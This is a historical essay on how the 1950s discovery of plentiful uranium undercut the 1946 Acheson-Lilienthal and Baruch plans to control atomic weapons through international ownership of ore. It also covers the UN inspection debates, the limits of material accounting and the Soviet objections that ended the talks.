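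The original $10,000 offer became a test of the Board's belief that rich ore was scarce. To win it, a prospector had to deliver 20 tons of ore or concentrate with at least 20 per cent oxide, from a place nobody had worked for uranium before. TIME's *Uranium Please* reported that nobody had claimed the money in almost three years. The Commission paid it only once before the offer expired in 1958. The ore the Commission bought at its buying stations averaged 0.31 per cent oxide, or about 0.26 per cent uranium. Very rich ore was scarce, at least in the United States, but the Commission obtained a great deal of uranium without it.

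### How prospectors found more ore

The Commission did much of the searching itself. Between 1948 and 1956 several hundred government geologists looked for uranium in the western states. Albrethsen and McGinley write that the government temporarily closed some 700 square miles of public land to private claims so that the geologists could explore it. When the Commission found ore there by drilling, it leased the land to private miners. It also helped improve more than 1,200 miles of road to mines and mills, and bought 28.6 million pounds of vanadium oxide. Without a buyer for their vanadium, the mills that treated mixed ore could not have produced as much uranium.

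Private prospectors joined the search because uranium is easier to look for than most metals. A Geiger counter detects its radiation, so people who knew little geology could recognise promising rock. In Canada any resident could look for uranium without a special permit. The Board had wanted to reserve prospecting for the Atomic Development Authority, but governments were now encouraging anyone with a Geiger counter to prospect.

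Geologists also mounted larger detectors on cars and aircraft. *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium* (McKelvey, Page and colleagues, 1951), a confidential report, described an airborne detector that the U.S. Geological Survey had been developing since 1949. The detector could pick up rock with the equivalent of 0.01 per cent uranium from 1,200 feet away, and complete coverage cost about $15 per square mile. At that rate, surveying an area as large as Colorado would have cost about $1.6 million. The method did not suit rugged country, and it could not find deeply buried ore because rock blocks the radiation.

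Geologists learned to find buried ore by recognising the rock around it. On the Colorado Plateau, ore tended to lie where the sandstone was unusually thick and had changed from reddish brown to a spotted yellowish brown, and where nearby mudstone had turned greenish grey. Nobody fully understood why, but McKelvey and colleagues wrote that these signs had "revolutionized exploration" there. Geologists also lowered radiation detectors into drill holes and sometimes picked up traces of an ore body that the drill had missed.

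Some of the most productive methods were much simpler. The Survey tested about 15,000 rock samples from museums, mining companies and the public. About 90 per cent contained essentially no uranium, but the rest led geologists to most of the American occurrences known by 1951 other than the Colorado ores and the sedimentary deposits.

The Authority could also have used these methods to map the world's uranium faster and more cheaply than the Board had reason to expect, but it would have found many more places to control.

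### New deposits and deposits already known in 1945

The table compares what American officials expected between 1948 and about 1950 with what the mines later supplied. The figures are in tonnes of uranium a year, converted from tons of oxide or concentrate.

| Source | Expected | Later supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 230 (Colorado Plateau) | 13,600 in fiscal 1961 |
| Canada | 115 at most | 7,300 in fiscal 1958, to the United States alone |
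| South Africa | 1,500 a few years after 1952 | 4,000 to 5,000 in 1957 |

The expectations for the United States and Canada covered only the near future, so what happened by 1960 does not prove them wrong. They show how little ore the Commission could count on when it started buying.

South Africa's uranium was known by 1945, when Groves listed the country's deposits as large, lower-grade and suitable for early development. The metal was in the gold ores of the Rand, the mining district around Johannesburg, at only a few hundredths of one per cent. This ore was poorer than the Central Asian ore that the Soviet Union was mining at great expense, but the gold companies had already dug and crushed the rock, and had piles of tailings from earlier years. Union Mines, the company that carried out Groves's survey, had searched through old publications during the war, and McKelvey and colleagues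 credit the whole development to that search.

South Africa needed a buyer. The U.S. Department of State described a proposed contract for 10,000 tons, most of it at no more than $9 a pound, with up to 1,500 tons at prices as high as $25. Officials hoped that production would begin in 1952 and eventually reach 2,000 tons a year. In December 1957 the British prime minister told Parliament that South Africa would sell the equivalent of 5,000 to 6,000 tons of oxide that year (Hansard, 1957). The buyer was Groves's Trust, renamed the Combined Development Agency.

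The Colorado Plateau was also well known in 1945, and Chenoweth credits the Union Mines survey with laying the groundwork for the Commission's exploration there. But some of the best American discoveries were in rock that Union Mines had not studied closely. In 1952 the geologist Charles Steen found a large deposit near Moab, Utah, in the Chinle formation, which Union Mines had examined in only one area. Prospectors opened another large district around Grants, New Mexico, and made major discoveries in Wyoming. In 1956 alone, they found ore in the United States containing about 80,000 tonnes of uranium, roughly 11 times the amount the Manhattan Project had obtained from all sources.

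Canada's wartime uranium had come from Great Bear Lake in the far north, but its later growth came mostly from new places. The largest discovery of the 1950s was at Elliot Lake in Ontario, where drilling in 1953 revealed huge bodies of ore with about 0.1 per cent uranium oxide. Prospectors had noticed radioactivity in the area a few years earlier but lost interest because surface samples contained little uranium. Water had leached it out of the exposed rock. By fiscal 1958 Canada was sending the United States almost exactly as much uranium in a year as the Manhattan Project had acquired in total.

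In Australia, miners had worked Radium Hill for radium early in the twentieth century, but Rum Jungle, in the Northern Territory, was unknown until a farmer found it in 1949. Australian output stayed fairly small in the 1950s. Prospectors found Australia's largest deposits, including Olympic Dam, and Canada's very rich ore in Saskatchewan only after 1966, beyond the decade or two that the Board was planning for.

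France is a more direct example of how control of raw materials could fail. It was not a partner in the Trust, but its geologists found good ore in central France in 1948, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1960. Nuclear Engineering International puts the early output of France and Gabon, a French colony until 1960, at 18,500 tonnes. That is much less than Canada's 84,500 tonnes, but enough for hundreds of bombs.

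These discoveries damage the Board's geological argument in one important respect. The Board had understood that high concentrations of uranium form only under "very special geologic conditions". Five years later, McKelvey and colleagues wrote that few elements, if any, were concentrated under a "wider, more varied set of conditions" than uranium. Both statements can be true, because the Board was writing about high concentrations. McKelvey and colleagues noted that ore with more than 0.5 per cent uranium came mainly from veins. But most of the uranium that Western governments bought in the 1950s came from poorer ore in other kinds of rock, which the Board's argument did not cover.

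The number of mines also grew far beyond what people had expected in 1946. The Nautilus Institute (2012) counts 1,017 operating uranium mines in the United States by 1960. Most were in a few districts, however, and they sent their ore to only 26 private mills. An agency might still have managed the districts and the mills, but it could hardly have run the industry as if it consisted of a handful of large mines.

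Besides this ore, the United States had a much larger amount of uranium in low-grade rock that nobody yet needed. In 1951 McKelvey and colleagues put known American reserves above 0.1 per cent uranium at 2,800 tons, leaving out several newly found deposits. They estimated that black shales contained another 1.2 million tons and phosphate rock 290,000 tons, mostly at around 0.01 per cent. "Reserves" here did not mean that anyone could mine the uranium at a profit. These low-grade deposits were the least surprising of all, since such rock generally holds far more metal than rich ore does, but the country could have fallen back on them in an emergency.

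### From shortage to surplus

American officials quickly stopped worrying about uranium. In April 1947 Lilienthal warned President Truman that imports were not in good shape. By December 1948, according to the Otago Daily Times, he was telling reporters that supplies were assured for the indefinite future and that there was "no sound basis" for thinking otherwise.

A year later, Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, said that the uncertainty of two years before had turned into "the assurance of adequate supplies" (Otago Daily Times, *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*, 1949). He gave much of the credit to new processes for low-grade Colorado ore, which had previously cost too much to treat. He said the United States could keep making bombs from American ore alone if a war cut off supplies from the Congo and Canada.

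Officials had reason to sound confident in public, especially after the Soviet test in August 1949. But McKelvey and colleagues wrote confidentially that American production had grown at a rate that "could hardly have been hoped for" in 1947. They were still too cautious about the future. They expected the country to import most of its uranium as long as it relied on ore above 0.1 per cent, and thought miners were unlikely to discover more than 2,000 tons a year in such ore. Discoveries in 1956 were more than forty times that rate.

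The Commission's purchase guarantee helped produce a surplus. Its existing programme ran only to March 1962, so in May 1956 it promised to keep buying until the end of 1966 so that companies would go on exploring. It would pay $8 a pound for concentrate and take up to 500 tons a year from each mining property, with no limit on the total. The big finds in Wyoming soon followed, and the size of the Grants district became clear. On 28 October 1957 the Commission announced that expanding production was no longer in the government's interest.

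In November 1958 the Commission withdrew part of its promise to buy uranium. After March 1962 it would buy only uranium from ore that companies had developed before 24 November 1958. Owners of more than 2,500 properties asked for a share of this market, and the Commission granted 800 allocations. Its purchases kept rising under earlier commitments until they peaked in fiscal 1961.

The first cutbacks came because miners had found so much ore. By 1962 the Commission also expected to need much less uranium through 1970 than American companies could supply, and the Nautilus Institute writes that defence needs had been met by then. The Commission did not want the industry to collapse before nuclear power stations needed fuel, so it paid companies to spread their deliveries over more years. Private sales had been legal since 1958, but nobody made one until 1966. According to the World Nuclear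 Association, world output had halved by the mid-1960s. The Commission's programme ended in December 1970.

In total the Commission bought 349 million pounds of uranium oxide from American producers for almost $3 billion, or about $8.50 a pound. That was well over twice the 1948 price of Congo uranium, but less than half of what Gustafson had expected American uranium to cost. In 1958 the Belgian government learned that the Combined Development Agency would probably not want any more Congo uranium after the contract expired at the end of 1960.

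## Inspection debates and the claim that unauthorised mining would be seen

The Board of Consultants hoped that a ban on national uranium mining would make cheating obvious, because any uranium mine not run by the Atomic Development Authority would be a warning. Baruch's advisers questioned parts of this argument in the spring of 1946, and United Nations delegates examined it in more detail that autumn. The delegates thought a government would find it hard to hide a uranium mine. Mines for other minerals whose ore also contained some uranium were a more difficult problem. Nobody could be sure how governments would respond to a warning.

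### How much depended on controlling the ore

The ban mattered a great deal because the Board wanted to keep inspection to a minimum. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, thorough inspection of a nation's entire industry would be "an unbearable burden", so the Board planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials. It hoped that control of ore and fissionable material would be complete enough to make elaborate inspection elsewhere unnecessary, and thought this more likely the sooner the Authority took over the ore.

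A gap in the control of ore would therefore have been serious. The Authority would still have owned the known enrichment plants and large reactors, but its inspectors would not have routinely visited other factories to look for secret plants or reactors.

Running the mines would also have made the Authority's own accounts easier to check. The Board pointed out that the Authority could plan its operations so that any diversion of material was easy to notice, and could leave a deposit unworked if reliable accounting there was too difficult. An outside inspector, by contrast, has to work with whatever mine the owner has built. The Authority would still have had to watch any deposit it left unworked, because someone else could mine it.

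### Whether governments would act on a warning

In *Memorandum of Conversation*, John Hancock, a partner in the bank Lehman Brothers and one of Baruch's main advisers, described a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's house on 5 April 1946. Oppenheimer seemed to him to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if a foreign nation broke the rules. Hancock was reminded of German and Japanese rearmament before the war. He wrote that everyone had known about it, yet other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have gone to war even if it had received the information officially. He also thought that attacking a country with atomic bombs for breaking an agreement would greatly strain America's "moral fibre", and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

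Hancock's objection would apply even if inspectors found every illegal mine. It is a particular problem for a system that relies on detecting mines, because mining is the first step towards a bomb. An early warning leaves more time to respond, but it is weaker evidence that a country is about to become dangerous, so a forceful response is harder to justify. The scientists advising the UN Atomic Energy Commission noted that diverting ore would not have serious consequences immediately, since a country would still need considerable time and industry to make weapons from it. In November 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium mining to begin, and it tested its first bomb almost seven years later. Another government that learned of a mine in the mine's first year would have had many chances to put off a confrontation.

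Baruch tried to solve this problem with penalties that nations would agree on in advance and no country could veto. The list of offences in *The Baruch Plan* did not mention mining, though an illegal mine might have counted as a "dangerous project" operating without a licence, the last offence on the list. The other offences included possessing a bomb and seizing the Authority's plants, and the treaty would have had to settle whether a small mine deserved a similar punishment. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized a working plant, so the case for immediate punishment was much stronger for a seized plant than for a mine.

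Officials may also disbelieve a warning. In 1947 the CIA discounted signs of large-scale Soviet uranium production because its analysts thought the country had too little ore. Unlike the CIA, the Authority's surveyors would have had access to the mines. But they too would have started with assumptions about where rich ore could be found, and might have been slow to believe evidence that contradicted them.

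### Uranium from mines that produce something else

Baruch's team also included a mining engineer, Fred Searls of the Newmont Mining Corporation, whom the United Nations (1946) listed as an associate American representative on the commission. Searls doubted that an international agency could manage all the sources of uranium. Hancock objected more specifically that uranium was often a by-product of mines that national economies needed for other reasons.

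South Africa, whose uranium came from gold mining, was the clearest example. A ton of ore with a fifth of an ounce of gold contained $7 worth of gold at the official price. If the same ton was 0.02 per cent uranium, it also contained just under half a pound of uranium oxide, worth about 65 cents at the price the Manhattan Project had paid for uranium from the Congo. By this rough calculation, the gold was worth about ten times as much as the uranium, and companies would have mined the ore for the gold alone.

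The by-products the Board had considered were mainly those of uranium mining. It expected the Authority to mine uranium and sell the vanadium and radium that came with it, which was practical because both were minor products. In South Africa, however, the Authority would have been running the gold industry, on which much of the country's economy depended. Understandably, Smuts, the prime minister, doubted that international control was compatible with national sovereignty.

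If the Authority left the gold mines to their owners, it would lose the advantage of the simple rule, because somebody might be recovering uranium unlawfully in a lawful gold mine. This is very close to the situation the Board wanted to avoid, in which abuse "would be very difficult to detect".

The United States had already used vanadium as cover for its uranium work, and the Soviet Union later used bismuth. These cases show that an observer could see a mine or a mill without knowing what it produced. Neither government faced international inspectors, so the cases do not show whether the disguise would have survived an inspection.

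The by-product objection can be answered fairly well, because mining gold ore does not separate the uranium from it. That requires a plant to dissolve the uranium and recover it from the solution, and inspectors can look for such a plant. They can also test the tailings from a gold mill. If the tailings contain as much uranium as the ore that went in, nobody has removed any. An agency could therefore leave the gold companies in charge of their mines and concentrate on the mills. It would still have to visit many businesses that had nothing else to do with atomic energy, and the Board had hoped to spare them those visits.

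### From ownership to dominion

The Board had proposed that the Authority either own deposits or control them under effective leases, and that it do all the actual mining in both cases. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch asked only that the Authority bring the world's uranium and thorium "under its dominion". The form of control would depend on "the geological, mining, refining and economic facts" of each type of deposit. Baruch gave no examples, but his wording would have allowed the Authority to take over a rich uranium mine such as Shinkolobwe completely, while leaving South African gold mines with their owners and controlling only the uranium.

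The change also suited mining companies. Baruch promised as little interference as possible with countries' economic plans and with existing "private, corporate and state relationships". Hancock's notes of the April conversation with Oppenheimer record a more optimistic view, that the problem was easier because there were "no vested interests outside of our own". That may have been true of reactors and enrichment plants, which hardly existed outside the United States, but it was plainly untrue of ore. A Belgian company was selling the Congo's uranium and bargaining hard over the price, and South African and American companies owned mines and waste heaps that also contained uranium. During the war a vanadium company had refused to let the Manhattan Project's own geologists into its mines in Colorado, and an international agency could hardly expect more cooperation.

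Dominion was easier to accept than ownership, but it made unauthorised mining harder to recognise. Later in the same speech, Baruch said that if only the Authority could lawfully conduct dangerous activities, visible operation by anyone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal". That is true of an enrichment plant, because his plan reserved enrichment for the Authority. It is true of a mine only if the Authority does all the uranium mining, and the passage on raw materials left that open. If a private company was allowed to go on mining, an inspector could not tell just by seeing it at work whether the mining was authorised. He would need to know the terms of the company's arrangement with the Authority and check that it was keeping to them.

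Governments would also have had to accept the Authority's dominion without knowing what it covered. Baruch said that nations could make fair plans for producing and distributing uranium only after everyone had current information on the world's supplies. The United States had the best survey but was keeping the results secret. It offered the commission enough information for "a reasonable understanding" of the proposals, with more to follow once countries had ratified the treaty. A country deciding whether to put its deposits under the Authority therefore could not compare them with those of other countries.

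### The UN commission's findings on declared mines

The delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission studied the problem one stage at a time, from the mine to the bomb. In the report they approved on 31 December 1946, they distinguished several degrees of control. Under inspection, outsiders check an operation that somebody else runs. Under supervision, they work alongside the managers every day and can require steps such as stopping work for a stocktaking. Under management, the agency appoints the people who run the plant. The Commission then decided how much control each stage needed.

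| Stage | Control considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection, with guards and independent weighing and testing |
| Refineries and metal plants | The same, plus the right to shut the plant for stocktaking |
| Enrichment plants | Management by the international agency |
| Large reactors | Depends on the design, but in many cases management |
| Plants that extract plutonium from reactor fuel | Management by the international agency |
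| Small research reactors | Licences and periodic inspection |

The commission found that inspection was enough at the mines, so international ownership of mines and of ore in the ground was "not to be regarded as mandatory". Control had to begin when the ore left the ground. Its position departed considerably from the plan of the Board, which wanted international ownership of the whole chain, starting with the deposits, and had unanimously rejected reliance on inspection alone. The commission kept international management for the plants that made fissionable material but was willing to leave mines in national or private hands.

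The commission reasoned that inspectors could ignore petty theft by miners, because making a few pounds of nuclear fuel takes many tons of ore. Well-run mines already tracked their ore to avoid wasting metal, and inspectors could check those records. Governments had long supervised the mining of precious minerals, where even small thefts matter, without seriously hampering the companies. The commission also thought a short course could teach an engineer to lead the inspectors at a mine. But it insisted that inspectors have unrestricted access and be completely independent of the local management.

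Some mines were harder to guard than others. Ore from an underground mine has to come up a shaft, where a guard can check each load. Low-grade ore sometimes lies near the surface, where companies dig it from open pits spread over a wide area. The commission saw no way to control the exits from such a site without guarding the whole area and, if possible, fencing it. Thorium was even harder to guard because it occurs mostly in sands that can stretch for hundreds of miles, and people can collect them with simple equipment.

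The commission still thought that safeguards might be less strict at low-grade mines, because a thief would have to move so much rock. At the average grade and recovery rate of the Soviet Union's Central Asian mines in 1946, the uranium for one plutonium bomb took about 60,000 tonnes of ore. Thieves could not carry that off unnoticed, but a government that controls the mine, the railway and the local police might send some of the ore to a second mill and leave it out of the records.

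Inspectors could not easily detect unrecorded removal of ore by comparing a mine's output with the amount taken from the ground. The commission warned that in most mines, sampling would give an inaccurate estimate of how much ore they originally held. In practice the accounts would start at the first reliable weighing, and any ore removed before then would not appear in them. The commission also pointed to old waste heaps at mines, mills and some chemical plants, which were too poor to have been worked for uranium but together might contain a good deal of it. It expected that substantial amounts of uranium would in future come from very low-grade ores containing other valuable elements, as soon happened in South Africa.

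### How inspectors would look for undeclared mines

If nations could own mines, a mine the Authority did not own would no longer be suspicious in itself. Cheating would instead mean running an undeclared uranium mine or secretly producing uranium at a declared mine of another kind. To detect either, the UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted governments to report rock formations that might contain uranium or thorium, and every mine large enough to be a possible source. Inspectors would then periodically visit all other mines, except where the geology ruled out uranium, to check that they were not producing it as a by-product.

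Aircraft would do much of the searching. The commission thought regular aerial photographs of likely areas would easily reveal new mines, and camouflage would do little to hide them. In forests or rough country, people on the ground could use seismic instruments to detect blasting. Inspectors might also examine goods travelling to and from remote areas, though this would help little if the goods went by water or seaplane.

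These methods support the Board's belief that a mine is hard to hide, but they give less support to its belief that a mine is a clear warning, because the commission acknowledged that an aerial photograph would not usually show what a mine was producing. Someone had to visit the mine and sample the ore. The commission therefore treated any mine in an area likely to contain uranium as sufficient grounds for an inspection. In a country with a large mining industry, inspectors would have spent most of their time at legitimate mines.

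Mines were easier to spot than some of the later stages of production. A secret refinery might look like any other chemical works, and the commission considered a secret bomb workshop almost impossible to detect. Enrichment plants and reactors were much more conspicuous because they needed large buildings and a lot of electricity or cooling water. A country that hid a mine and a refinery would still have to hide an enrichment plant or a reactor before it could make a bomb.

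The search for unauthorised mines depended on the right to fly over a country and travel through it, and the Soviet Union gave little sign that it would grant that right. When the delegates discussed aerial and ground surveys, the Soviet expert, Professor Alexandrov, said that the proposals had more to do with economic and other matters than with secret uranium mining, and he declined to take part. He had a point, since the commission itself conceded that inspectors under any adequate system would learn about activities unrelated to atomic energy. A government that feared attack had reason to worry about foreigners photographing its industry. But without such surveys, nobody could have had much confidence that an illegal mine in Siberia would be seen.

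Some of the commission's confidence also came from assuming that the inspectors would be competent and loyal to the agency. It had not yet worked out how the safeguards would operate together, and it warned that "an ineffective system of control would be worse than none".

### How much uranium the accounts could miss

Even inspectors who can go everywhere cannot measure everything exactly. A refinery's accountants compare the uranium that comes in with the uranium that goes out, allowing for what remains in the tanks and pipes and what is lost in waste. The two totals never match perfectly because of small errors in weighing and chemical analysis. The UN Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the uncertainty at some well-managed refineries was about 1 per cent of the uranium entering in a year.

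Before the war, the world produced about 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year, so a 1 per cent accounting error would have been 10 tonnes. That was slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb took, but less than half of what the Nagasaki bomb required. World output is now about 60,000 tonnes a year, and the same percentage error would be 600 tonnes, enough for 25 bombs of the Nagasaki type.

The problem is somewhat worse than these figures suggest. The commission used "uncertainty" to mean the probable error, which is the size of error that a measurement has an even chance of exceeding. Because errors can go in either direction, an honest refinery would appear to be missing more than 1 per cent of its uranium about one year in four. An agency that raised the alarm each time would soon lose its credibility. If the errors follow a bell curve, an agency willing to accuse an honest refinery only one year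 in twenty has to wait for a shortfall of about 2.4 per cent.

| World output (tonnes a year) | 1 per cent (tonnes) | Nagasaki-type bombs | 2.4 per cent (tonnes) | Nagasaki-type bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (before the war) | 10 | 0.4 | 24 | 1 |
| 34,000 (1959) | 340 | 14 | 830 | 35 |
| 60,000 (now) | 600 | 25 | 1,460 | 61 |

A government that took the full 2.4 per cent would still have about a 50 per cent chance of escaping notice, because a measurement error in its favour could hide part of the loss.

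These totals treat the world's uranium as if it all passed through one refinery. If 25 refineries of equal size shared today's output and their errors were independent, some of the errors would cancel out, and the probable error for the total would fall to about 0.2 per cent, or 120 tonnes. The errors would cancel less if all the refineries used the same slightly inaccurate method of analysis. But a government that wanted to cheat would do it at its own refineries. Each of the 25 would handle 2,400 tonnes a year, and 1 per cent of that is 24 tonnes, which is still enough for one bomb.

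The yearly figure also assumed that the refinery shut down periodically so workers could clean out the equipment and measure its contents. Between these stocktakings, the commission wrote, the uncertainty over about a month might be several times as great. If it were 3 per cent, the probable error on a month of today's world output would be about 150 tonnes, enough for six bombs. Inspectors therefore needed the right to close a refinery whenever they became suspicious.

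Inspectors could also check refineries that treated concentrated ore by comparing each refinery's radium and uranium accounts. Uranium slowly decays into radium, so ore that has lain undisturbed for long enough contains the two in a nearly fixed proportion. A manager who falsified one account would have to falsify the other to match.

In 1946 most delegates could not tell how large a loss of uranium would be dangerous, because the amount needed for a bomb was secret. The commission's scientists, working from published information, estimated that the raw material readily available each year would make between 70 and 3,500 bombs. If they based this on the prewar output of about 1,000 tonnes, a loss of 10 tonnes could have meant less than one bomb or as many as 35.

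The Authority's own refineries would have made much the same weighing errors as national ones, and a dishonest employee could have used those errors to hide a theft. But the Authority's managers would have had no national bomb programme to supply, whereas a government's managers might have been ordered to divert uranium.

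## How far the control plan depended on scarce ore

If every government had accepted the American plan in 1946, the Atomic Development Authority would have spent its first ten years taking over uranium deposits while prospectors kept finding more. Summerscales thinks abundance made control of the mines unworkable. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's study for Congress, gives more weight to the later discoveries than to the disagreements among American experts in 1946 over how manageable the ore was. Both judgements are about mines, but the Authority would also have owned the enrichment plants and large reactors. No country could make a bomb without an enrichment plant or a large reactor, however much ore it had. Abundant uranium would probably have defeated the attempt to own every deposit, but control of atomic weapons could still have worked as long as the plants were hard to hide.

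### How abundant ore could have defeated the plan

The Board of Consultants wanted the Authority to deal with the ore first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called control of raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress", and the treaty might require the Authority to certify that it had the ore under satisfactory control before it took on certain other functions. If there had been only a few rich mines, certification might have taken a few years. But by 1960 the United States alone had over a thousand uranium mines, and South African companies were extracting uranium from gold ore. The Authority would have been trying to certify control of an industry that kept growing, and later steps, such as taking over the American plants and bombs, might have had to wait.

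Plentiful ore would also have made compensation harder. The Board had not decided how to pay mine owners, but if ore was scarce, the Authority would at least have wanted the deposits it bought, whereas if ore was plentiful, it would have had to buy many deposits it did not need or leave them with their owners and keep watching them. The United States faced a small version of this problem in 1958, when it cut back its uranium buying and mine owners competed for the remaining market.

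That dispute was between one government and its own citizens, but the Authority would have had to settle such disputes between countries. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the delegates expected an international agency to set mining quotas for all countries. Each new uranium district would have given another government a reason to demand a larger quota.

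Abundant uranium would also have made a government's seizure of the Authority's plants more dangerous. The Board admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that guards could not hold a plant against the country where it stood. A country with no uranium of its own could use the stocks it captured but would have trouble getting more. If it had mines, it could keep the plant running. Inspectors would also have learned less from seeing a mine if more mines for other minerals had uranium in their ore.

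### How the plan could have survived

The Board did not expect the list of deposits to stay short. It wanted the Authority to survey the world continuously and study ways of using poor ore, so the discoveries of the 1950s would not have taken the Authority entirely by surprise. That foresight would have been of limited help, because running a thousand deposits is much harder than knowing about them.

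The plan's protections at the later stages depended less on ore being scarce. The Board thought the production plants might be the most dangerous part of the industry. It wanted the Authority to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no great advantage over the others. Such a government would also need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and other countries would have that time to respond whether uranium was scarce or common.

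Enrichment plants also stayed rare for much longer than mines did. In 1966, at the end of the "decade or two" the Board was planning for, the only countries with large enrichment plants were the five that had tested atomic bombs: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A few others, such as India, had reactors big enough to make plutonium for bombs. An agency could have tracked all these plants and reactors far more easily than the world's mines.

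An invented example shows how much detection depends on the plants. Suppose a secret bomb programme needs a mine, a refinery and a plant to enrich uranium or make plutonium. Inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding the refinery, and their chances of finding the three sites are independent. The table gives the chance that they miss all three.

| | 80% chance of finding the plant | 30% chance of finding the plant |
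|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of finding the mine | 7% | 25% |
| 10% chance of finding the mine | 13% | 44% |

If abundant ore makes illegal mines harder to detect, a cheat's chance of escaping nearly doubles, but inspectors still catch most cheats. If plants are hard to find as well, nearly half of the cheats escape. The chances of hiding a mine and hiding a plant would not really be independent, because a government that is good at hiding one site is probably good at hiding others. The example also ignores timing, and finding a mine gives years more warning than finding a plant. Still, it suggests that control of ore is a backup, most valuable when plants are easy to hide.

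Enrichment plants later became easier to hide. Gas centrifuges, which spread from the 1970s, need much less space and power than the plants of the 1940s did. The public learned of Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz only in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed it. This was long after the Board's planning period, but an agency that had given up controlling ore by then would have had one less way to detect such plants.

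The UN commission dropped the idea of international ownership of uranium deposits before most of the discoveries were made. Goldschmidt writes that after many sessions it decided that ore would belong to the country where it lay until someone mined it. The international agency would then own it as a trustee for all the member states. An agency with these powers could have coped with thousands of deposits if it could reliably weigh the ore taken from them. The commission knew this would be difficult at some mines.

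### Why the talks failed

The Soviet Union objected to international ownership, to the kind of inspection the Americans wanted, to losing its veto, and to letting the United States keep its bombs while the new system took shape. These disputes ended the negotiations, not disagreement about how much uranium the world had.

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". *The Baruch Plan* reports that he argued the agency would interfere in countries' internal affairs and make arbitrary decisions about matters that were theirs alone. He had some reason to worry, because the agency would have set quotas for atomic energy production as well as for mining, and the Soviet Union could count on only one other vote in the commission, Poland's. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes a draft directive of November 1948 on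 how the Soviet delegation should respond to a quota system. The Soviet Union held that quotas were useless unless nations also banned atomic weapons.

The Soviet Union gave some ground on inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the inspection Baruch proposed could not be reconciled with national sovereignty. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

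A fuller Soviet plan followed in June 1947. Mines and plants would stay in national hands, but an international commission would inspect them periodically, weigh and analyse their materials, and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in France the next day that the plan was "a new concession". Most of the other delegations thought it inadequate. The Soviet Union would not let inspectors stay in a country permanently, and the majority complained that its proposals "virtually ignored" secret facilities. This was slightly unfair, since the plan did allow special investigations. But it explicitly gave inspectors access to atomic facilities, not to the country as a whole, so they might have struggled to search for an undeclared plant.

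The dispute over the veto was more about the United Nations than about atomic energy. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the organisation. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who thought Baruch's stand gave the Soviets the wrong reason to reject the plan, because they could argue about the veto instead of the substance of control. The United States was also unwilling to let other countries commit its forces. In 1948 a Senate committee wrote that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over military action. Removing the veto would have made little practical difference if the offender was a great power, since punishing it could have meant a world war whatever the voting rules.

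The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, while the United States wanted control first and never said exactly when it would give up its bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that the rest of the world could not arm. By Goldschmidt's count, the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948, but it had sent most of its army home and was relying on those bombs to contain the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union was relying on secrecy, because American bombers could not easily attack its factories without knowing where they were.

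The plan to control ore made this dispute worse. Goldschmidt points out that the Authority's first task, a worldwide inventory of uranium, would have brought foreigners into the Soviet Union well before the United States had to surrender its weapons. Abundance would have added to the difficulty, because if more kinds of rock could hold useful uranium, the surveyors would have needed to see more of the country and the United States might have kept its bombs longer.

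Historians disagree about whether better American diplomacy could have produced an agreement. Wu criticises American officials for designing an effective system without asking what the Soviet Union could accept, and for overestimating how long their monopoly would last. She also notes that the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, less than a month after the talks opened. She cites the historian Joseph Lieberman, who suggests that the Soviets might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as their sphere of influence. Wu says this cannot be proved or disproved. Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of why the talks failed, but according to Summerscales he also faulted the United States for relying on the United Nations instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly.

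The Soviet documents Holloway discusses make an agreement look less likely. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway thinks Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that Stalin was unwilling to accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty.

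Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, and it is unclear from the cables how Stalin would have answered a better offer. But the first Soviet reactor started up six days before the commission approved its first report, and more generous terms on mining would hardly have persuaded him to shut it down.

### Where international control begins now

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants that belong to countries and companies, a system close to the one *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected. Goldschmidt sees a closer resemblance to the Soviet proposals of 1947, which he compares with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and checks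 on their nuclear material). The Soviet plan, however, would have routinely sent inspectors to the mines.

Full IAEA safeguards do not cover mining or ore processing. They begin when a plant turns out uranium that is pure enough, and of the right composition, to enrich or make into fuel, or when a country imports such material. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, explained in 2015 that yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from ore, falls outside this definition. A conversion plant must still purify it and turn it into a form that can be enriched or made into fuel.

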